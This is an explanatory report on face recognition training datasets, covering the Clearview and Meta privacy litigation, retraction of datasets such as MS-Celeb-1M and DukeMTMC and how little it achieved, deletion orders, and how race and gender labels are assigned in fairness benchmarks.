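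The British case is the one Clearview has fought in court. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* (2025), from the chambers whose barristers represent both sides, gives the history. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. Clearview argued that the ICO had no power over it. The First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023, finding that Clearview's activities lay outside the scope of the law because its clients were foreign law enforcement and national security agencies.

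The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The judges' summary addresses two issues, one of which is an exclusion for activities outside the scope of EU law. The tribunal held that the exclusion covers only matters that member states have reserved to themselves, and that a private company does not fall under it just because it sells to governments.

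The other issue is whether Clearview monitors people's behaviour, because that would bring it under the UK's version of the GDPR even without a UK office. Clearview's staff do not watch anybody, but the tribunal held that monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that somebody can later use it to profile a person. Ashfords reports that the judges compared this to a security camera, which monitors a place as soon as it starts recording, even if nobody looks at the footage. They also noted that Clearview's pictures show people drinking, smoking or attending sports events. The tribunal also held that the law would apply to Clearview even if it did no monitoring itself, because its work relates to its clients' monitoring.

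This reading could matter to dataset creators abroad. A US university that scrapes and sorts photographs of people in Britain is also collecting data for others to use later, but it would come under UK law only if those uses amount to profiling. Training a network on a million faces probably isn't profiling, but using a dataset sorted by name as a gallery for police software might be.

Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*, expects it to interest many data protection lawyers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that the court has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates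 to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law's scope. To win, Clearview must succeed on the first point and at least one of the other two. Rijo relies on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened on the regulator's side.

Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argues its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The second claim may be less exaggerated than it sounds, because to delete UK residents' data the company would first have to work out which of its billions of faces belong to them.

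The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still hear Clearview's objections to the fine itself, and the ICO cannot collect it while appeals are pending. More than four years after the fine, no British court or tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law.

### Clearview AI in the United States

In the US, Clearview faced private plaintiffs who could collect from it. In 2022 it settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union under the Illinois act, agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the US and to stop serving Illinois police for five years. The settlement has probably changed its business more than any other legal action.

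A separate class action sought money, but Clearview had little, so the parties settled for a share of the company. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026) puts the stake at roughly 23%. It would turn into cash if Clearview went public or was liquidated, or if a court-appointed official sold the stake. People whose faces Clearview had collected would therefore have profited from its success in selling searches of them.

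Two members of the consumer group Public Citizen objected that the deal made class members endorse the conduct they were suing over, possibly for nothing, and did not order Clearview to change anything. *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* (Biometric Update) reports that 23 state attorneys general also opposed it. The trial judge approved the settlement anyway in March 2025, which is understandable because Clearview might go bankrupt and leave the class with nothing. *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* (Bott, 2026) reports that the judges at the appeal hearing cited that risk when they pressed the objectors to name a fairer alternative.

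The Seventh Circuit struck down the settlement's approval on 13 July 2026 because of how the lawyers had divided the proceeds. Illinois residents had a strong claim under their state's act and most other Americans had a weak one, so the two groups' interests conflicted. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026) quotes the court's finding that no named plaintiff was in a position to represent only the nationwide class. The Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) notes that the judges found no substantive fault with the equity stake or with the lack of an order against Clearview. The parties must now negotiate again or go to trial, and a new deal with better representation could still pay in shares.

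### The suits over Flickr photographs

A company that only trains or tests software on a face dataset is harder to sue than one that runs a search engine, as Clearview does. Two Illinois men, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, found this when they sued over photographs they had posted on Flickr. The photographs had ended up in Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM released in 2019 to help developers reduce bias. In 2020 they sued IBM under the Illinois act, and then Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst, alleging that all four had obtained copies.

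The plaintiffs who sued IBM under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act could show that their pictures were in its dataset because NBC News had obtained a copy and built a tool that let Flickr users look up their account names. IBM argued that the act's exclusion of photographs protected it, but in September 2020 a federal judge in Chicago rejected this argument and let most of the case proceed.

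The suits against Microsoft and Amazon ended in October 2022, when a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies without a trial. An Illinois law applies outside the state only if legislators clearly say so, and this act does not. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the relevant events took place primarily and substantially in Illinois. They lived there and had uploaded their photographs there, but the people who downloaded the dataset for Microsoft and Amazon worked in other states. The judge did not have to decide whether the companies had needed permission.

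Facebook failed with a similar argument over Tag Suggestions, a feature that scanned users' photographs and proposed names for the faces. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a class action by Illinois users to proceed even though Facebook's servers were elsewhere, and the company settled for $650 million. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate suit over voiceprints, also lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram. The users in the Amazon try-on case were also in Illinois when the tool scanned their faces, though Duane Morris notes that Amazon may still challenge each class member's proof of location.

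The act seems to protect a company's own users much better than it protects strangers. A user in Chicago deals with the company from Illinois and may have an account that proves it. A person in a scraped dataset has no dealings with the people who download it, who can be in any other state.

Other states leave enforcement to officials, who can sue without assembling a class. Texas sued Meta over face data in February 2022 (Vanian, 2022, *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the ‘most intimate data’*) and later settled for $1.4 billion. That case also concerned the company's own users.

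### The suit over Meta's smart glasses

More recently, on 4 September 2026, a father and son from Illinois and a father and daughter from California sued Meta in a federal court in Chicago. Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, says that Meta used photographs from its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, to develop NameTag, a face recognition system for its smart glasses, and to train image generators called Emu and Muse Image. The proposed national class covers everyone in the US whose images have been on either platform since September 2021.

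Journalists at *Wired* found inactive code for the unreleased NameTag in the Meta AI app in June 2026. According to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, the code would turn faces the glasses capture into faceprints and compare them with others stored on the wearer's phone. Meta called the suit meritless. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) reports that Meta also said it had not shipped NameTag and had been open about using public posts to improve its AI.

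In November 2026, Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports two defences, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on either.

Meta's first defence is that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their photographs. This is much harder for them to show than it was for Vance and Janecyk, because Meta has not published its training data for them to search. Meta is asking for evidence that only it has, and plaintiffs can normally demand a company's internal records only if their case survives a motion to dismiss. Meta has said that it trains on public posts, so a judge could still infer that it used the pictures. This inference is stronger for the image generators than for NameTag, whose training data Meta has not described. However, it is less clear that training an image generator involves scanning face geometry, which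 a recognition system can hardly avoid.

If the defence succeeds, companies will have a reason to keep their training photographs secret. IBM was open enough with its dataset that people could find themselves in it and sue.

Meta's other defence is that it owns a financial services subsidiary. The Illinois act exempts "a financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution" that is subject to a 1999 federal law on banks' handling of customer data. Much depends on whether the wording requires the affiliate itself to be subject to that law. If not, any company affiliated with a financial institution that is subject to it is exempt in everything it does, including face recognition. If so, the subsidiary's payments business would not protect Meta's work on smart glasses.

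Meta's argument has some support, since several federal judges have exempted universities from the act on the grounds that they make student loans. But those universities were lenders themselves, while Meta wants a subsidiary's exemption to cover its parent company. Legislators who wanted to spare banks from two sets of rules probably did not intend to let a social media company escape both. A ruling for Meta would also give other large companies an easy way to avoid the act.

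### The EU proposal to loosen the GDPR

While these cases continue, the EU is considering a law that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of its data omnibus package. The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act, including Article 4a on using sensitive data to detect bias.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that some data without names would no longer count. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, against the votes of Germany, Austria and Estonia. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that they largely kept the existing definition but want new rules on replacing names with codes, which would make AI training easier. They would also let companies with a legitimate interest train on personal data even without replacing names, though people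 would keep a right to object. The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027, and its negotiations with member states can begin only after that.

For ordinary photographs, the member states' text would mostly write into law what companies already claim under Article 6. Face recognition also has to comply with Article 9, which covers special category data. The Commission's original proposal included a new exception for using such data in AI training, but developers would have to try to avoid collecting it and remove any they found. That exception suits a company that picks up some medical details by accident while scraping the web for text, but not the creators of a face recognition dataset, who collect biometric data on purpose.

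The right to object would also help Instagram users more than people in scraped collections, who rarely learn that they are included. The company can notify Instagram users before it trains on their pictures.

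## How dataset creators answered criticism and what retraction achieved

Few people in these datasets knew they were included, so most of the pressure on dataset creators came from researchers and journalists. The most effective critics were Adam Harvey and his collaborator Jules LaPlace. Their project MegaPixels, which had produced the London installation, later became Exposing.ai. In January 2021 they added a tool that lets Flickr users check whether researchers have used their photographs. They identify who has used a dataset mostly from published papers, so they miss many companies and police forces that publish nothing.

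In April 2019 the Financial Times published an investigation that drew on this work. By the summer of 2020, the creators of at least five datasets had stopped distributing them.

### What the creators did

MS-Celeb-1M was the largest of the five. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, counts more than 100 research papers that used it, from companies including IBM, Hitachi, Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii, and from China's National University of Defense Technology. Some users followed Microsoft's suggestion to gather more pictures. Researchers at a joint laboratory of SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong searched online for the published names and collected about seven million images of another 285,000 people.

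Microsoft took the MS Celeb download site offline in spring 2019 without an announcement. Murgia's *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set* (2019) first reported the removal in June. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed the dataset because the research challenge was over. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* also reports that the company said it had intended the site for academic purposes.

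In 2018 alone, more than 90 research projects in China reported using DukeMTMC, a dataset of footage of students walking between lectures. Some of these projects were at surveillance companies such as Hikvision and CloudWalk. Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) dates the dataset's removal to April 2019. One of its creators then apologised in the same student newspaper. He admitted breaking two conditions set by the university's review board, which approves research on people, by filming outdoors instead of indoors and by releasing the footage without protections.

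The withdrawal of DukeMTMC forced an event at a leading computer vision conference in 2019 to drop the dataset, according to a talk by Harvey reported in Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*. The organisers replaced it with a dataset collected in China, which may only have shifted the problem to other pedestrians.

Stanford removed Brainwash, the café footage, at the request of a researcher who had used it in a study, according to The Lowdown (2019). A spokesperson said the university was committed to protecting people's privacy, but Harvey notes that the researchers never apologised. The professor behind the telephoto pictures in Colorado took his dataset down temporarily because the Financial Times article had exposed some of its metadata. He said he had protected the students by waiting five years before releasing the pictures.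 The delay would have stopped anyone from using them to work out a current student's timetable, but most adults are still recognisable after five years.

The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the challenge had concluded and that maintaining the platform would be too burdensome. By then, thousands of organisations and individuals had asked for the data. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace Dataset*, found requests from Europol, Huawei and Hikvision in records that the New York Times had obtained, though a request does not prove that the data was used. The website of the Oxford Town Centre dataset also disappeared in June 2020, with no announcement.

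The creators of Labeled Faces in the Wild kept distributing it but added a warning in the autumn of 2019. The notice says that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose, mainly because it represents many groups of people poorly. Companies submitted only three of the 38 results added to its public results table before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

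### How the creators defended themselves

Dataset creators and their institutions mainly argued that the people pictured were celebrities, that the use was academic and that the images were public. IBM made a different argument, that its dataset would help developers reduce bias.

Microsoft's researchers argued in 2016 that recognising celebrities "represents public interest". This is a reasonable defence of using pictures of film stars, whom strangers recognise anyway, but their dataset also had 69,219 images of 798 journalists. Its lists included prominent critics of surveillance, such as the author Shoshana Zuboff and the cryptologist Bruce Schneier, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces privacy promises.

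In 2021 the research firm IPVM found documents describing a Chinese system for tracking foreign journalists, which Huawei was helping to build. Huawei researchers had trained models on MS-Celeb-1M in 2018. *Microsoft Celeb* reports these facts together, but they do not show that the dataset contributed to the system.

The documents better support the academic defence, because Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research. But Microsoft also ran a face recognition competition with the dataset in 2017. The winner, the Beijing company OrionStar, advertised its result in a press release. Microsoft could answer that a company in a research competition is doing research, but then the word "academic" would exclude very little.

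The defence also weakens with time. Somebody who released face photographs in 2007 could honestly have expected only researchers to want them, because researchers usually build a benchmark for a problem that no product can yet solve. If the benchmark succeeds, products follow. The best accuracy on one version of the Labeled Faces in the Wild test rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021.

The argument that the images were public is weak for a dataset such as MS-Celeb-1M, which gathered scattered pictures and sorted them by person.

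It is also unclear whether the creators conceded any of this by withdrawing their datasets. Harvey considers Duke's quiet removal a tacit admission of guilt. Microsoft admitted nothing and attributed its removal to the end of a competition, which is not a common reason to delete data. The removal came within days of a second critical report, which suggests that the criticism influenced the decision. The explanation matters because researchers who hear only that a competition has finished have no reason to delete their copies.

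### What happened to the data afterwards

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, tested whether retraction worked. The three Princeton researchers chose Labeled Faces in the Wild and the two most cited retracted datasets on their list, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. They searched for derivative datasets, which other people make by cleaning, relabelling or cutting down an earlier one, and for models trained on the images. They then sampled 946 papers that cited any of these, and Peng read each one to determine which version, if any, it used.

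For the two retracted datasets, the sample covered about a fifth of the papers. It contained 127 uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the retractions:

| How the 2020 papers used the data | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Model already trained on it | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

That scales up to roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year. A blog post by the same researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counts at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

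Some of the 2020 papers were probably already under review when the creators withdrew the data, and other authors may have begun their research earlier and not heard of the withdrawal. The retractions may also have deterred some researchers, but the study cannot show how many papers would have used the datasets without them. On the other hand, the count misses derivatives that the team did not find.

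Most uses of the Duke data involved DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures of single pedestrians that other researchers had cut out of the video. Making this set took little more than the original annotations and a program. It remained available after Duke's website disappeared. The retraction still gave students some protection, since Peng and colleagues could not find the original video anywhere, and its more than 14 hours of synchronised footage reveal more about a student's movements than cropped pictures do.

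Microsoft's retraction of MS-Celeb-1M did not stop people from using it. In June 2019, somebody uploaded the dataset to Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, and users in at least nine countries were soon sharing it. That October, Imperial College London and the face recognition project InsightFace ran a competition that used cropped faces from the dataset, with prize money from Huawei and another company. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and released a smaller version of the dataset.

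Neither Microsoft nor Duke's website asked people to stop using the data. Researchers asked on Reddit where to find a copy, and one said a thesis depended on it. After critics faulted Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures of people and objects, for offensive labels, its creators asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. A clear request seems better than silence, but it probably would not have stopped everyone, since scientists often keep citing retracted papers.

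The researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, who criticised the labels in several image collections, also argue against deleting datasets completely, because people need access to a dataset to study its influence on systems already in use. Their concern would justify keeping a copy in an archive that vets its readers, but would hardly justify an open download.

### Why licences did not stop commercial use

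Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M barred commercial use and redistribution, but developers largely ignored both terms. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on the dataset. Only three repeated the restriction to non-commercial research, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could therefore download a face recognition model without seeing Microsoft's terms. The official copy of the licence disappeared when Microsoft closed the website.

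Developers also disagreed about whether such terms cover trained models. The team found 14 online discussions of the question. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes they do not, because the alternative would be extremely inconvenient. Representatives of two popular programming tools, Keras and PyTorch, leaned toward the same view but would not give a definite answer. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, which is unavoidable because companies rarely disclose what they trained a product on.

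The DukeMTMC licence also barred commercial use, but a police force or an army that tracks people with the data is not a commercial user. A better-written licence could name trained models and surveillance, but it would still bind only the people who accept it. The people in the photographs are not parties to it, so generally only the licensor could enforce it.

### Papers that still use the data in 2026

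Researchers still use versions of MS-Celeb-1M. In 2026 Linghu and colleagues tested their fairness method on Racial Faces in the Wild, whose images come from MS-Celeb-1M, and on VGGFace2, which its creators also withdrew. Xiang and colleagues found that creators had revoked seven of the 27 datasets in their comparison, typically without saying why.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe their sources more openly in *How Private is Private?*. They compare methods of face de-identification, which alter a picture so that software no longer recognises the person. Their test set draws on four large collections with about 69.55 million images in total, including MegaFace and MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.8 million images. After filtering for picture quality and demographic balance, they kept 99,928 images of 2,069 people.

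Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody obtained individual consent for any of the four collections, and that MS1MV2 comes from a dataset that has drawn scrutiny. They publish lists of file names instead of pictures, restrict the lists to research and offer removal on request. They argue that the release "exposes nothing beyond the public sources", which is fair, at least for the lists themselves.

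However, the lists are useless without the photographs, which the paper directs readers to get from the original providers under the original licences. Microsoft and the University of Washington had stopped providing their datasets years earlier, so anyone repeating the experiment must find unofficial copies of some of the photographs.

Every new benchmark gives more researchers a reason to obtain copies of the pictures. The study could still be defended on the grounds that the pictures already circulate and that better privacy tools might benefit everyone, including the people in them. Stating where the pictures came from lets a reviewer object, but it changes nothing for the people shown unless someone objects.

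### Why a request for deletion fails

A journalist who finds her pictures in MS-Celeb-1M might reasonably start by asking Microsoft to delete them. The company can delete whatever it still holds and confirm that it no longer distributes the dataset, but it cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded.

Copies on a file-sharing network are harder to remove because anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. No operator holds a central copy or a list of recipients. Even if one website agrees to remove its link, another could add it the next day.

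The creators of derivative datasets can be identified, and some might agree to remove her. But she would have to write to each of them, and many of the datasets label people only with numbers. To find her number, she would probably have to obtain the dataset and run face recognition on it. Other companies may also have received her pictures. For example, Racial Faces in the Wild uploaded MS-Celeb-1M images to a service run by Megvii, whose technology Chinese police have used, to sort the people in them.

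A person's influence is hardest to remove from a trained model. Training adjusts millions of numbers slightly for every picture, so the model has no separate entry for that person that a developer could erase. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without their photographs. Researchers are also developing methods that remove one person's influence with less computation, but neither approach affects copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

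Even successfully removing a person from training data would do little to protect her from recognition, which depends on whether her picture is in a gallery that somebody searches. The case for removal rests on her right to decide whether others use her face, and on the signal it gives future collectors.

### The Everalbum order

In one case, a regulator did make a company delete its models. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs and could group them by who was in them. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also kept the photographs of people who had deactivated their accounts, although it had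 promised to delete them.

Everalbum extracted millions of faces from users' photographs and combined them with faces from publicly available datasets. It used these images to develop face recognition software, some of which it sold to other businesses.

The order, which the FTC finalized in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete the pictures of users who had deactivated their accounts, face embeddings it had computed without users' express consent, and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. It imposed no fine. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a new model trained without Ever users' data, so losing the earlier models was probably manageable.

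The order would not have helped most people in scraped datasets. Everalbum was penalized for breaking a promise to its users, and scrapers usually make no promise to the people in the pictures. The people in the public datasets that Everalbum had mixed with its users' photos gained no lasting benefit either, because the company could still train a new model on those datasets alone.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices even when a company hasn't broken a promise. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, after the system had falsely flagged shoppers as likely shoplifters. In principle, the FTC could use the same power against a company that trains on scraped faces. But it has little authority over non-profit universities, where several of the criticised datasets originated.

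### What each response changes for the person in the photograph

Some creators let people ask for individual pictures to be removed and kept the rest of the dataset online. Nvidia lets Flickr users look up their account name in FFHQ, its collection of 70,000 Flickr portraits, and request deletion. IBM invited photographers to send links to the pictures they wanted removed from Diversity in Faces but did not publish a list of the pictures it had used. Both procedures depend on the photographer, so a wedding guest who appears in a picture would have to find out who took it and persuade that person to request its removal.

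| Response | Example | Effect for the person shown |
|---|---|---|
| Removal without an ethical explanation | MS-Celeb-1M | The official download ends, but holders of copies have no reason to stop |
| Apology | DukeMTMC | The person may learn what happened |
| Request to delete all copies | Tiny Images | Conscientious users may comply, but nobody checks |
| Warning notice | Labeled Faces in the Wild | None, since the pictures stay online |
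| Research-only terms | Wei and colleagues' test set | Some users stay away, but the person cannot enforce the terms |
| Removal on request | FFHQ | The picture is missing from later downloads |
| Order to delete models | Everalbum | The company loses its software too, but the order covers only its users |

Someone pictured in a dataset who mainly wants an admission of wrongdoing might prefer an apology to an order to delete models. For control over the pictures, when the creator acts matters more than how, because anything done after the dataset is published as an open download reaches only some of the copies.

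Peng and colleagues therefore recommend that creators supervise a dataset from the start, for example by reviewing each request for access when the risks are high. A creator who knows who has the data can at least tell those people when someone withdraws consent. Peng and colleagues also want conferences to require authors to check whether a dataset has been retracted, which would give researchers a reason to avoid derivatives as well. The dataset creators they spoke to were wary, saying that the work already earns too little recognition and that having to supervise datasets might discourage people from creating them.

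## How race, gender and skin tone labels are assigned

A face dataset is of little use for a fairness audit if nobody has recorded the race, gender or skin tone of the people in it. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) collected 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019. They listed the 160 datasets that the papers mentioned and read the documentation of the 92 that consist of still images of people. Of these, 34 gave no information about race or gender, 25 gave only totals for the whole dataset (such as 56% women and 44% men), and 33 had a label on each image.

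When a face dataset has no demographic labels, the main reason is that its creators did not need them. To train a recognition network, they only have to know which pictures show the same person, and a name or number is enough for that. The documentation of FERET, the US government's photo collection from the 1990s, acknowledges questions about the ages, races and sexes of its subjects but explains that the priority at that stage was to test algorithms on many people.

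Scraping makes race even harder to label, because web pages rarely state it. In the EU, adding ethnic labels probably brings a dataset under the strict rules for special category data, which may deter more careful creators.

Creators who label their images seldom explain the categories. Scheuerman and colleagues found an explanation in only one of the 25 collections that gave totals, counting either a citation or a claim of expertise as an explanation. They found no consistent scheme for race, and gender was nearly always "male" or "female". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, reaches a similar conclusion and warns that the missing explanations make the categories look more objective than they are.

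### Self-reported labels

A self-reported label records how people describe themselves, within the choices a form offers. It is the only kind of label the person controls, and usually the most expensive, because someone has to contact everyone in the dataset. Creators who recruit volunteers, as Xiang and colleagues did for their consent-based dataset, can ask them directly.

Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, avoided the expense of collecting labels by using public records. Brazilian politicians declare their race or colour when they register for an election, and the team matched these declarations to 547,519 video frames of 5,103 elected politicians. The labels use the Brazilian census categories, which are white, black, yellow, indigenous and *parda*. *Parda* is the largest group (45.3% of the population in 2022), but US and European schemes have no equivalent. Diano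 and colleagues leave the word untranslated because "mixed race" would imply a claim about ancestry. The category depends on appearance and social perception, and people of the same descent may declare different categories. An auditor using a US scheme would have to split Brazil's largest group or merge it with another.

Self-reported labels also depend on why people were asked for them. Diano and colleagues note that electoral quotas and public funding may influence what politicians declare, so they treat the labels as administrative statements. The politicians made them for an election, not for a face recognition test. An ethics committee approved the project, and the politicians pictured in the paper agreed in writing to appear there, but a self-reported label does not mean that a person consented to being in the dataset.

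### Labels from annotators

A perceived label records what somebody else sees in a photograph. The best-known collection of such labels is FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs, mostly from Yahoo's list of Flickr pictures. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) balanced the photographs across seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. They started from the US census categories and split off groups that they thought looked clearly distinct. They counted Latino as a race because they believed people could judge it from a face, and dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found too few pictures of them.

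Three online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, Kärkkäinen and Joo asked another three, and discarded the picture if the new workers did not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every picture where the model's answer differed from the workers'.

The finished dataset took at least 325,000 judgements, but its labels don't show how much the workers agreed. A face that two workers call Latino and one calls Middle Eastern gets the same label as a face that all three call Latino. The procedure also drops the faces that people find hardest to classify, so the dataset probably fits the categories more neatly than the population it came from. The recheck may add to this, since it only covers labels that depart from the usual pattern.

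Lin and colleagues trained and paid 66 annotators to label Face4FairShifts, a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three annotators labelled each image on 42 points, the majority answer became the label, and five other people checked random samples. This took about 12.6 million answers. The only racial categories were Asian, Black and Others, so White, Latino and Middle Eastern people all fall into one group. Many of the faces belong to cartoon characters, whose labels can only record how annotators perceive them.

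Lin and colleagues also had four AI models label 2,000 of the images and scored the models against the human labels. They present the results as evidence that the human labels are reliable, but the scoring treated those labels as correct, so it could not have revealed human mistakes.

At the other extreme, a single person labelled all of *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026). The team started from WIDER FACE, an older benchmark for software that finds faces in pictures of events such as parades and concerts. The annotator recorded each face's perceived sex and whether it looked Asian, Black, Indian or White. If the annotator marked a face as undetermined or as belonging to another group, the team removed the whole image. This avoids forced guesses, but it excludes Native Americans, for example, and everyone photographed with them. About 71% of the remaining 16,256 images fall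 under White.

Because there was only one annotator, there is no agreement rate. Moussi and colleagues instead checked the labels with a face recognition network and found that most faces with similar embeddings had the same label. This shows that the annotator was consistent, but not that the labels match how the people identify, because the network also relies on appearance and could group a person with the same wrong faces as the annotator did.

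Dataset creators rarely measure how uncertain their labels are. *Skin Deep* (2023), a study of how researchers label skin tone, found only two works that reported any analysis of uncertainty.

### Labels from a classifier or a stand-in

A classifier can label a million photographs at almost no cost. Each inferred label is a prediction of what the annotators of the classifier's training photographs would have said, so the classifier copies their categories and adds its own errors.

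*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can tell which AI generator made a picture. To balance its 4,000 real face photographs by gender and race, the researchers selected them using a classifier trained on FairFace. Their description of this step mentions no check against human judgement, so the set is balanced only according to the classifier's labels. Labelling errors probably do little harm in a test that doesn't compare groups of people, but in a fairness audit they could change the measured gap between groups.

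Diano and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark's creators use a model to build it and then test a closely related model on it, the results can look better than they should. For instance, the classifier used for labeling might fail on the same blurred or dark faces as the system under test, so those faces would be put in the wrong group or left out.

Some dataset creators infer race from nationality or name, which are easy to obtain because celebrity databases often list them. But nationality indicates citizenship, and many countries have people of several races. Khan and Fu (2021) add in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that borders are often accidents of history that do not follow differences in appearance. Names are also unreliable because many Filipinos have Spanish surnames, many Black and White Americans share surnames, and some people change their names when they marry.

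### How far datasets disagree about the same categories

Khan and Fu tested whether racial categories mean the same thing across four datasets that use nearly the same ones (Asian, Black, South Asian and White). They reasoned that a classifier trained on a dataset's labels learns the rules its annotators followed, so they could compare the rules by comparing classifiers. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on 80% of the data, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other three datasets.

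| Training dataset | People in it | Accuracy on its own held-out faces | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Faces in the Wild | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Racial Faces in the Wild | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the other datasets, losing between 5% and 20% of its accuracy. Some of this loss would occur even if race were labeled the same way in every dataset, because a classifier trained on only 800 people will struggle with unfamiliar faces.

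To separate the two explanations, Khan and Fu divided each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. They compared how consistently the classifiers labelled faces from the other datasets, using Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of judgements that agree and $P_e$ is the share that would agree by chance. If 80% of pairs agree and 25% would agree by chance, kappa is 0.55/0.75, or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

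Three classifiers trained on separate thirds of one dataset generally agreed with each other more than four classifiers trained on different datasets did. When they labelled FairFace, for example, the average kappa was 0.60 within a dataset and 0.55 across datasets. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because thirds of one dataset share its gaps as well as its rules. If a dataset has no Ethiopian faces, all three of its classifiers could make the same mistake about Ethiopians and so agree.

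More convincingly, the disagreements centre on particular people. In the two datasets with several photographs of each person, the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about some people across their photographs and agreed about others almost every time. Bad lighting in one photograph would not produce this pattern.

The four classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian at 0.73, South Asian at 0.645 and White at 0.615. Khan and Fu suspected that high agreement came from a narrow idea of who belongs to a group. They collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups. Kappa was 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians, and 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians. It was lowest, at 0.35, for the Baloch people of western South Asia.

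Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, which the researchers chose by hand, so the exact values are uncertain. But differences this large suggest that the categories work best for people who fit a stereotype. A company that reduces its errors for "Asian" faces on one dataset may therefore have done little to reduce its errors for Filipinos.

### Skin tone as an alternative to race

Labelling skin tone avoids having to decide who belongs to which race. The approach spread after Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial gender classifiers did worst on women with darker skin. Some researchers use skin tone as a stand-in for race. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), online workers rated the skin colour of each person in a set of photographs three times. The study uses skin colour because it is the most visible sign of race, and distinguishes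 this observed race from a person's racial identity.

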